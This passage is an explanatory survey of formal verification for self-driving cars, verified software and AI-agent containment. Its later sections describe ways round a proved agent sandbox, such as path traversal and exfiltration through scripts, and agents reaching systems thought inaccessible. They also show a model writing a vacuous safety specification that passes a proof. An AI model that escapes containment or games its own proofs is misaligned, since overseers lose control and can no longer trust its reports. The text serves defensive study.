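NHTSA uses the ODD mainly to investigate. In its letter, it asked Waymo what the ODD is in each area where its cars drive, whether the cars treat school buses differently in different ODDs, and whether each car that had passed a stopped school bus was inside its ODD at the time. In 2026, Waymo also used the ODD as a stopgap. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. Waymo had no permanent fix, so by 20 April it had tightened its weather restrictions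 and updated its maps, as NHTSA (2026) confirmed in a letter about the recall. In June, Waymo recalled its software again because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and it restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy.

Both problems occurred within the ODD as it was then defined. A domain that allows rain and freeways will sometimes include flooded lanes and closed roads, whether or not the software can handle them.

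### A following distance with a proof

Engineers can also try to prove that a car behaves safely inside its ODD. The best-known attempt is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a highway can't stop the cars around it from hitting it. RSS aims instead for a car that never causes a crash. Under its five rules, the car must not hit anyone from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something other drivers give, must take care where visibility is poor, and must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another.

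The rule about hitting from behind becomes a minimum distance to the car in front. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the rear car speeds up until it responds and then brakes only as hard as it has promised to. The required distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_lead)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, and a is the most it may accelerate during that time. The least braking it will then apply is b_own, and b_lead is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

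Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 s, the acceleration is 3 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The table gives the distance for two values of the rear car's braking.

| Part of the formula | Own braking 4 m/s² | Own braking 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance during the response time at 20 m/s | 10.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Extra distance from accelerating | 0.4 m | 0.4 m |
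| Braking distance from 21.5 m/s | 57.8 m | 77.0 m |
| Less the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Required distance | 43.2 m | 62.4 m |

A car that falls below the required distance must make what the paper calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a until its response time has passed, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The proof is by induction. The distance was safe until just before the response began, so the car still has enough room to respond, and no crash can occur before the distance is safe again. The same argument applies each time the distance becomes unsafe. A car can calculate the response for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest result.

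*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this rule, with a separate theorem for cars driving towards each other in the same lane, where both have to brake. If each is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², with the other figures as before, they need about 136 m between them. The study treats the two cases separately because it assumes that a car must stop and change gear to get from one to the other.

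Suppose engineers set b_own to 4 m/s², but a wet road reduces the car's actual braking to 3 m/s². The car stays 43.2 m behind the one in front, as the rule requires. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 39 km/h. The proof is still correct, but the guarantee fails because the car can't brake as hard as the proof assumes. Rain would probably reduce the front car's braking too. If it fell by the same quarter, to 6 m/s², the safe distance would be 54 m, still more than the 43.2 m the car keeps.

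Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for different values on wet roads, ice and snow. The car then has to know how slippery the road is before it brakes, which is a problem of grounding. If it always assumed a wet road, it would leave a 62 m gap in dry weather too. In the paper's more extreme example, the rear car assumes no limit on how hard the front car might brake. It must then treat every car ahead as if it were standing still (a 68 m gap here), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent traffic from flowing normally. The theorem doesn't determine how much caution is reasonable, so they want regulators to choose the values.

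### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was on a mapped route at under 45 mph, on a dry road with street lights, so it was inside its operational design domain (ODD). The National Transportation Safety Board obtained the car's data, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the software interpreted what the sensors detected.

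The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software might predict that they would cross if it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's past positions.

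| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
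| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so and detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, because false alarms could otherwise cause needless violent manoeuvres. Uber intended the delay to give the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. When it ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent a crash, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

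Without the pause, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph, even if it had braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed. Uber limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 left. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m under the same limits.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. That was a perception failure, but the main problem was a state the software did not represent. After reclassifying her, it no longer used her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was moving whatever her label. It therefore could not distinguish a newly reclassified "other" object walking across the road from one lying still at the same spot. The software also had no goal for people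 who cross away from a crosswalk.

Uber's software did not properly represent jaywalking pedestrians, even though the company trained its operators for encounters with them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. The operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The omission was therefore not one of the obscure ones that the qualification problem makes unavoidable.

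After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changed and to treat crossing between crosswalks as a possible goal. It also removed the one-second pause and let braking build up four times as fast. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. That version both classified her correctly and predicted her path, so the simulation can't show how much each improvement contributed. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

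### Waymo and the stopped school bus

The five RSS rules are about collisions, but traffic law contains many other duties. All 50 American states require drivers to halt for a stopped school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, as CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) notes. It is easy to write this as a formula:

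□ ∀b ( signals_active(b) → ¬pass(b) )

A car must never pass a bus b while the bus's signals are active.

Media reports about a driverless Waymo in Atlanta prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2025. The car had come out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses have cameras, then reported 19 more incidents. In one of them, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

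Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the official form for a recall. The cars' software was supposed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a different method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With this version, a car could stop for a school bus, wrongly conclude that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on. Written as rules, the two requirements are

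signals_active(b) → stay

impeding(b) → move

A car can't satisfy both formulas if its software classifies it as impeding a bus with active signals. Waymo's software may not contain explicit formulas like these, but if it did, a solver could find the conflict, just as Greenlight checks company rules for contradictions.

These cases lacked a rule about which requirement comes first. Waymo's update added one that gives precedence to staying stopped. The problem began with a faulty prediction that a bus with its stop arm out was trying to leave, but the mistake would have been harmless if staying stopped had already taken precedence. The feature for priority vehicles was older than the August release, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with that release. As with the amiodarone alert, an unchanged rule began to fail after its inputs changed.

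### Whether the fix held

Waymo installed the update in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025. It attributed 12 citations to the conflict, the last on 14 November. Austin's cameras kept recording violations after that. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two of the company's cars, and that the district's transport director said two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) lists the latest violations, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24.

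The incident of 12 January had a different cause. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reports that an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other passenger cars also passed the bus.

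The car had stopped as it should, and nothing in the preliminary account suggests that it misjudged which rule took priority. But a human assistant wrongly answered that the signals were off, so the variable signals_active received the value "false". The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the assistant gave that answer.

There may be other causes too. Waymo dates the first event caused by the conflict to 22 September 2025, but *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's nine recorded violations go back to May. Any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. The recall could therefore remove one cause of school bus violations and leave others in place.

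In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that its cars had improved significantly and had received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but citations depend on someone recording the violation, and schools were closed for part of that period.

It is hard to tell how often the cars got this wrong. An Austin police official said that the district had issued over 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, so Waymo's 24 might seem few, but that about 98% of recipients didn't get a second one. This treats Waymo as a single driver, which is fair in that the cars share their software, but a fleet meets far more buses than any person does. Waymo says its cars encounter school buses thousands of times each week. If that means at least 2,000, they had 40,000 or more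 encounters in 20 weeks, and the 33 violations in Austin and Atlanta would be fewer than one in a thousand. The true rate may be higher, since other districts may have missed violations and many encounters probably involved buses that weren't loading. Still, coverage could have been above 99.9% while cars kept driving past children.

### 95 trillion combinations

Engineers would rather find such gaps in testing than on the road, but testing the car in every combination of conditions inside the ODD would take too long. Suppose they describe a situation with 20 attributes, such as weather, road type and the nearest pedestrian's position, and give each attribute five possible values. That makes 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. At one simulated test per second, the tests would take about three million years.

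Pairwise coverage needs fewer tests, because it only requires every pair of values from two different attributes to occur together in at least one test. The 20 attributes form 190 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 4,750 combinations to cover. Since a single test covers 190 of them, pairwise coverage takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen are enough in practice.

| Test | Wet road | Night | Pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
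|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so four tests achieve full pairwise coverage of the eight situations. They leave out a wet night with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so a car that fails only when all three conditions hold passes every test.

The method assumes that one or two attributes are enough to trigger any failure, that five values per attribute capture the differences that matter, and, most importantly, that the list of attributes is complete. For Tempe, a list that included where pedestrians cross would have produced the right kind of test, and Uber's training course suggests that its staff could have written such a list. The school bus conflict is harder to cover because it depended on the software classifying the car as impeding a priority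 vehicle, which isn't a road condition and would probably not be on anyone's list. Tests run before August 2025 would also have missed it because the new release introduced the behaviour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that any list of test scenarios can justify confidence in an automated car. Developers may tune the software to pass the listed scenarios, and even if they don't, passing is only weak evidence that it will handle similar ones.

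### Estimating what nobody has seen

Testers can also estimate how much their list leaves out. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses only the record of what has happened so far. If a log contains N observations, and n₁ of them are of a kind that occurs exactly once in the log, the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is roughly

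n₁ / N

Suppose a test fleet logs 40 obstacles: 18 parked vans, 11 cyclists, 6 sets of roadworks, 2 fallen branches, a sofa, a horse and a loose balloon. Three kinds occur only once, so the chance that the next obstacle is of a new kind is about 3/40, or 7.5%. This estimate works because, if we take each obstacle in turn and compare it with the other 39, only the sofa, the horse and the balloon are of a kind not found among the rest.

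The estimate doesn't require a list of possible obstacles, which partly answers McCarthy's objection that people have no set of possibilities to assign probabilities to. However, it gives only the total probability of all new kinds of obstacle and can't identify them. If 20 kinds appear only once in a log of 100,000 obstacles, the estimated chance that the next obstacle is a new kind is only one in 5,000, but a fleet that meets 10,000 obstacles a day can be expected to meet about two new kinds daily.

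The estimate assumes that future observations will come from the same mixture as past ones. It would not hold for a fleet that moved from Phoenix to a snowy city, or that started using freeways. Observations also have to be roughly independent, so a hundred sightings of the same roadworks shouldn't count as a hundred pieces of evidence.

The harder problem is deciding what counts as a kind. Recording the colour and make of each parked van would make many of the 18 unique and raise the estimate sharply, while recording only "obstacle" would reduce it to zero. Testers need categories that separate situations calling for different behaviour, but choosing those categories takes the same knowledge they lack when they choose a specification's variables. An automatic log can also miss new kinds. Uber's software classified the woman in Tempe as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", so a log of its labels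 would have contained no new kind.

A new kind of obstacle does not necessarily cause a failure, either. Testers have to drive to estimate the failure rate directly, and rare failures take a very long time to appear. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that an event with probability p has at least a 14% chance of not occurring in 1/p trials (closer to 37% for rare events). They put the rate of fatal accidents for human drivers at one per million hours and propose that automated cars should be a thousand times safer. At 30 mph, evidence for that would require about 30 billion miles of driving, and testers would have to start again after any change to the planning software. Waymo's August release, for example, included a new prediction method, so miles driven before it may not count.

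### Stopping when unsure

One reply is that a car doesn't need a list of everything that can go wrong, because it can slow down or stop whenever it meets something it can't interpret. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation, meaning that it drives within set limits without a human ready to take over, and should be able to stop safely if something fails. This fallback can cover situations that nobody listed, provided the car detects them.

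The Tempe crash offers some support for this. Uber's software had a category for objects it didn't recognise, but treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The car could have slowed down for them instead. Uber's modified Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off, partly because the two sets of radar interfered with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, this simpler system avoided the crash in 17 and reduced the impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a separate system that didn't depend on Uber's predictions would very probably have helped.

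But a cautious fallback can cause needless emergency braking, which is why Uber had introduced its one-second pause. Suppose a car meets an unrecognised danger in one minute out of 10,000, and its detector catches 99% of these but raises a false alarm in 1% of ordinary minutes. The car would stop needlessly about 100 times for each real danger. After Uber removed the pause, it reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

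Even a justified stop can cause trouble. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's cars froze at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. On a railway crossing or in a fast lane, stopping may be the most dangerous choice. Waymo's rule about priority vehicles was meant to limit the harm that a stationary car can do, but it sent cars past school buses. Another fallback is to ask a person for help, but the person asked on 12 January was wrong.

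Narrowing the ODD is cruder but more dependable, because it works even if nobody knows why the car fails. On 20 November 2025, Austin's school district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had paused service during those hours or planned to. According to the district, Waymo refused. The pause would have prevented violations during those hours whether they came from the conflict between rules, a remote assistant's mistake or something not yet discovered. It would also have removed about eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours.

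## Software with machine-checked proofs and the bugs found in it

Software suits formal proof better than driving does, because a program's own code determines most of what it does. In a machine-checked proof, a tool confirms every step of the argument that the code satisfies its specification. Such proofs exist for an operating system kernel, a compiler and some of the encryption code in Firefox. Researchers who searched such software for bugs found many, nearly all of them outside the proved code.

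### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined the research prototypes IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent when a server crashes or a message gets lost. IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one. Chapar provides a weaker guarantee, that anyone who sees an effect, such as a reply, can also see its cause.

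The researchers read the code and specifications, identified each system's assumptions, and tested whether they were true. One of their tools interfered with the network and disk in ways that a real operating system permits, for example by duplicating messages or interrupting a write. They also checked each system for bugs found in the others or in unverified systems. In total, they found 16 bugs.

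| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashes when a request arrives in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build program reports success after the prover has crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | A proof still passes after someone removes the check for repeated requests |

(The paper's text mentions four bugs in tools at one point, but it describes three, which is the number that gives 16.)

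The crash in the first row happened in Verdi, which received requests over TCP. TCP may deliver a message in pieces, but the connecting code assumed that one read would return the whole request, so it tried to decode a fragment and failed.

Verdi could also lose data. After every 1,000 events it saved a snapshot of its state to disk and cleared its log. But it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed both. The developers had assumed that a save either happens completely or not at all, so their model left out half-finished saves.

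One of the 11 bugs was in a function that Verdi's tools had generated from proved code. The function called itself once for each log entry that a server had missed, and after more than 500,000 missed requests it ran out of memory for these calls. Its logic was correct, but the proof did not cover memory use.

The bug in IronFleet's specification is more debatable. If a reply gets lost, a client may send "add 1 to the counter" again, and the servers should add 1 only once. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the proof still passed, so the proof did not guarantee against double counting. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property.

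### What the researchers did not find

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for errors in the protocols, the rules by which servers coordinate. They found none, although these protocols are notoriously hard to program. A year of bug reports from four unverified systems included 555 bugs. Only 12 were protocol bugs, though each system had at least one. Another 390 were in storage and management tools, which the proofs in the study did not cover. The researchers warn against comparing the verified and unverified systems' bug totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users.

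The researchers attribute the absence of protocol bugs to redundancy. A proved component can break its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a flaw in the specification or the tools hides it, whereas in unproved code one mistake is enough. Most of the bugs they found were in a few hundred lines where proved and unproved code meet, so they wrote tests for those lines. These tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

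### Verified libraries nine years later

The developers of HACL\*, a cryptographic library that Firefox and Linux use, have proved about 245,000 lines of its source code. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that they twice found errors in the specifications in nine years. More often, users found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unproved code that connect the library to different machines.

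Bhargavan's company, Cryspen, also develops a newer library called libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 flaws in libcrux and a related library, nine in unproved code and four in specifications and proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another of the nine, a 32-bit message counter returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the library reused numbers that are secure only if used once.

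The flaws in specifications and proofs led to a dispute. On 12 February 2026, Bhargavan wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi's company replied the same day with three, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) (CE Labs is its name for Cryspen). One concerned a step that expands a small number y, stored in d bits, back to a larger scale:

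round(3329 × y / 2ᵈ)

A program can round a quotient to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor, here 2ᵈ⁻¹, before dividing and dropping the remainder. The formal specification instead added 1664, the constant for the reverse operation, which divides by 3329. With d = 1 and y = 0, the specification gave 1664/2 = 832 instead of 0.

The code used the right constant, so it gave different results from the specification. Nobody could have completed a valid proof that the two matched, and the attempt would have exposed the error. This contradicts Symbolic Software's claim that even a completed proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. The error went unnoticed because the project's settings made the proof tool accept that part without checking it. The settings also hid a false statement in another proof, that 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit.

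None of the three errors made the library compute a wrong answer, so they don't refute Bhargavan's claim if "verified code" means the code that runs. Symbolic Software has the stronger case about the documentation, which listed the module containing the false statement as fully verified. A user could reasonably have taken this to mean that a tool had checked the proof.

Specifications that require something impossible are fairly easy to find by trying to prove them. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that write verified software, includes an audit in which agents tried to prove that specifications were false for the reference program, impossible to satisfy or in conflict with each other. The audit found 38 defects in nine of the 43 released projects, plus six groups of specifications that no program could satisfy together. This method would not find an omission like IronFleet's, because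 a correct program satisfies a specification that requires too little.

### A verified compressor under attack

A test in April 2026 gave a more flattering picture of proof. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file compressor, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. One theorem guarantees that compressing up to a gigabyte of data and then decompressing it returns the original. (On its own, that theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that left every file unchanged, but lean-zip has other proofs about its compression format.)

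kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent would not know the code was verified, and had the agent attack it. The agent mainly used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to make it fail. More than 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified application code.

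They did expose a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If a malicious file listed a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum exceeded the largest number the machine could represent and wrapped round to 23. The program then tried to read a vast amount of data into 23 bytes of memory. The agent also found a way to crash the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had verified.

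A proof can cover all inputs and still miss a way of using the software. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes a small test program that opens a data source, reads from it once and closes it. A prover confirmed that this program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes. The library it calls can still read past the end of its memory, but only in a state that the program's single read never reaches. The proof would not cover an agent that called the same library functions in a different order.

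### Treating the model as a source of arbitrary actions

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will choose well, but the framework that carries out its choices is ordinary software. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply formal proof to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. PocketFlow represents an agent's job as a graph of steps, in which the result of each step determines the next.

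The proof treats the language model as a function with no body. Dafny, the verifier that Soteria also uses, assumes only that the function returns an action of a permitted type, such as a request to read a file or call a tool, so it must account for every possible action at every step. The proof therefore applies whether the model is confused, has read planted instructions or is trying to escape.

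Moon and Varshney's policy has three parts. The agent may read only paths in its workspace, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a fixed number of steps. In the paper's notation, s is the framework's state before an action a, e is the event that the framework emits in response, and s′ is the state afterwards. A policy Π is true or false of each such step. The theorem is that for every sequence of actions the model might choose, and every step i,

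Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

Suppose the workspace is the folder /work. If the model requests /work/report.txt, the framework emits a read event. If it requests /private/keys.txt, the framework emits an event with no effect, which the policy also allows. The model can make any number of requests.

The proof uses a simple abstract model of the framework and a detailed one. Dafny first checks that the abstract model satisfies the policy whatever actions it receives. It then checks that the two models start in matching states, and that for each step of the detailed model, the abstract model can take a step with the same action and a corresponding event. By induction, every run of the detailed model corresponds to a run of the abstract one. A final condition ensures that if the abstract step is safe, so is the detailed one. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python, which runs the agent.

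Soteria has to verify a new plan for each task, whereas this proof covers everything the model might do within a given workflow. However, the proof guarantees much less about each action, because the policy limits which tools the agent may call but not what it may do with them.

### The trusted base

Moon and Varshney list what must still be trusted after the proof: the policy, the definitions that match the abstract model to the detailed one, Dafny's verifier and compiler, the code that turns the language model's text into a typed action, and the assumption that the modelled events correspond to what the running system does. The language model, its training and its prompt do not need to be trusted, which is the method's main attraction.

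Most of these parts resemble places where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

| Trusted part | Possible failure | Similar bug in the 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It omits something its authors want | IronFleet's specification allowed double counting |
| Dafny and its supporting tools | They accept a false proof or generate wrong code | IronFleet's build program ignored a crashed prover |
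| Correspondence between events and effects | The system does something other than what the model describes | Verdi destroyed both snapshots in a crash |

The second row matters because IronFleet also used Dafny. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes how researchers fuzzed Dafny's verifier and compiler, and warns that if a compiler silently generates wrong code, the compiled program loses the guarantee that its source code had. Fuzzing has already led developers to fix fifty bugs in Frama-C, a verification tool for C programs.

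The file rule in PocketFlow's theorem counts a path as inside the workspace if it starts with the workspace's own path. If the workspace is /work, the path /work/../private/keys.txt meets this rule, but ".." means "go up one folder", so the path leads to /private/keys.txt, outside the workspace. Unless other code works out the real location first, the agent can read the keys while the theorem remains true. This is a failure of grounding, since the start of a path only roughly indicates where the file is.

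Moon and Varshney also tested the compiled Python with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and the code recorded only permitted events. This is useful evidence about the compiler, but the test can't detect effects that the framework never records, just as a monitor can't check facts missing from an agent's trace.

### Effects outside the interface

The guarantee applies to the real world only if every external effect available to the agent passes through the checked interface. Moon and Varshney call this condition "effect exclusivity". For example, if the approved list includes a tool for running Python scripts, the agent could write a script that uploads a customer's file to a website. The framework would record one permitted tool call. The theorem would still be true, but the policy would never apply to the upload, because it happens inside the script and no event represents it.

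Amazon's Cedar rules, including those that Greenlight drafts, can't block actions that bypass the gateway where AWS enforces the rules. Agenra also has a formally verified core, but it depends on ordinary Python code to send it each call.

Effect exclusivity depends on the whole computer, and people can easily misjudge whether it holds. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their agents had reached outside systems that test designers had thought were inaccessible. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw that let users gain extra privileges on Linux and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, which restricts what the whole process can do, so that one layer may stop what the other misses.

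*Tether* (2026) proposes observing what an agent's actions do to the system, including network connections that a script opens, and checking these effects against a policy written in Lean. In tests on coding agents, it blocked every attack within its scope, with false alarms in under 5% of harmless runs. It would catch the upload in the example if it observes that kind of effect. This approach assumes that the list of effects the software can observe is complete, instead of assuming that the list of tools is. The list of effects is probably easier to complete, because programs have fewer ways of reaching a network than reasons for doing so.

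Another option is to give the agent fewer powers. Moon and Varshney point out that a framework with a narrow set of actions gets a strong guarantee, while one that offers a general command line gets almost none. Their proof covers just four types of action. A customer service agent might manage with a few dozen types, but a coding agent would lose much of its value if it couldn't run new code.

### Proofs that constrain nothing

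Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specification and proof for two workflows. In one of these, an agent could read only documents on an approved list. The researchers' template for safety conditions had a list of tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. The relevant condition was

∀x ( x ∈ tool_calls → x ∈ allowed_tools )

where ∈ means "is in". It is false only if tool_calls contains something that is not allowed.

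They ran the process with and without letting the model see the source code while it wrote the conditions. Without the code, the model used the tool lists as stand-ins for the document lists, so the condition really did restrict which documents the agent could read. With the code, it noticed that the workflow had no list of tool calls to check. It left tool_calls empty at every step, which had this effect:

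| Document the agent reads | Approved? | Contents of tool_calls | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | yes | none | true |
| Payroll file | no | none | true |

An empty list contains no forbidden items, so the condition is true whatever the agent reads. Dafny correctly accepted the proof.

The researchers had included checks against worthless specifications. In one, they removed most of the proof's content, and in another, a language model inserted a plausible mistake. The altered proof had to fail each time. Both versions of the document specification passed because the alterations broke other parts of the proof and did not test each safety condition separately. Moon and Varshney suggest also checking that every list in a safety condition is non-empty in at least one reachable state.

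Fonseca and colleagues had found a simpler case in Chapar. A test program was meant to confirm that anyone who saw the post "Uploaded" could also see its photo. It first checked that the post read "Uploaded", then mistakenly checked that the post was not empty instead of checking the photo. The second check could never fail, so the test would have passed even if the photo had disappeared.

They recommend breaking a program on purpose to see whether its proof then fails, as they did with IronFleet's seven lines. For the document agent, a developer could remove the code that compares documents with the approved list. If the proof still passed, the developer would know that it did not depend on that comparison. The method's usefulness depends on what the developer chooses to break. When the researchers automated it for IronFleet, their tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average, depending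 on the function, to find a harmful change that the proof allowed.

A good specification can also be weakened later. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that when a proof fails shortly before a release, a company may weaken the specification until the proof passes. It recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code. An agent that maintains its own proofs could weaken its specification in the same way, so a person should at least approve any change that makes it less strict.

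## Proofs against a model of the physical world, from aircraft to general AI

A program's code determines which tool calls it will allow, so Moon and Varshney could work from PocketFlow's code. To prove that two aircraft won't collide, engineers also need equations for things nobody programmed, such as how aircraft move and how quickly pilots react. Researchers have done this in detail for ACAS X, an airborne collision avoidance system. Others hope to do something similar for AI systems whose effects on the world are far more varied.

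### A puck around the aircraft

In the 1970s, after a series of mid-air collisions, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop a system that would tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft came too close. Large passenger aircraft must now carry this system, called TCAS. ACAS X is a complete redesign of TCAS for busier skies and drones. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) worked with the designers of ACAS X to examine a version still under development.

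ACAS X gives pilots only vertical advice. It has 16 advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and it can also report that no action is necessary. It chooses by looking up the positions and speeds of the two aircraft in a huge table of scores. The designers calculated the scores with a program that penalises near-collisions heavily and each advisory slightly, because needless alerts disturb pilots. A near-collision means that another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's aircraft, a zone shaped like a flat puck.

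The table is too large for a direct proof that its advice is safe, so Jeannin and colleagues began without it. For each advisory, they worked out the positions from which a pilot who follows it will avoid a near-collision, and proved that these "safe regions" are correct. They then compared the regions with the table.

### The lowest path the pilot can take

Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot to climb. In the simplest version of the model, she reacts at once, the two aircraft fly straight towards each other, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, keeps the same vertical speed throughout. Let v be her climb rate at the start and u the rate she has to reach, both measured relative to the intruder. She accelerates upwards at a or more until she reaches u, then climbs at u or faster. If she does the bare minimum, she has gained this much height on the intruder after t seconds:

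h(t) = vt + ½at², while t < (u − v)/a

h(t) = ut − (u − v)²/(2a), from then on

She may climb harder than this, so her aircraft is always on this path or above it. Let r be the horizontal distance at the start, c the closing speed and H the intruder's initial height above her (negative if it is below). The intruder is in the safe region if

∀t [ |r − ct| > 500 ∨ H < h(t) − 100 ]

At every moment, the intruder must be either outside the puck's width or more than 100 feet below the lowest height the pilot could have reached.

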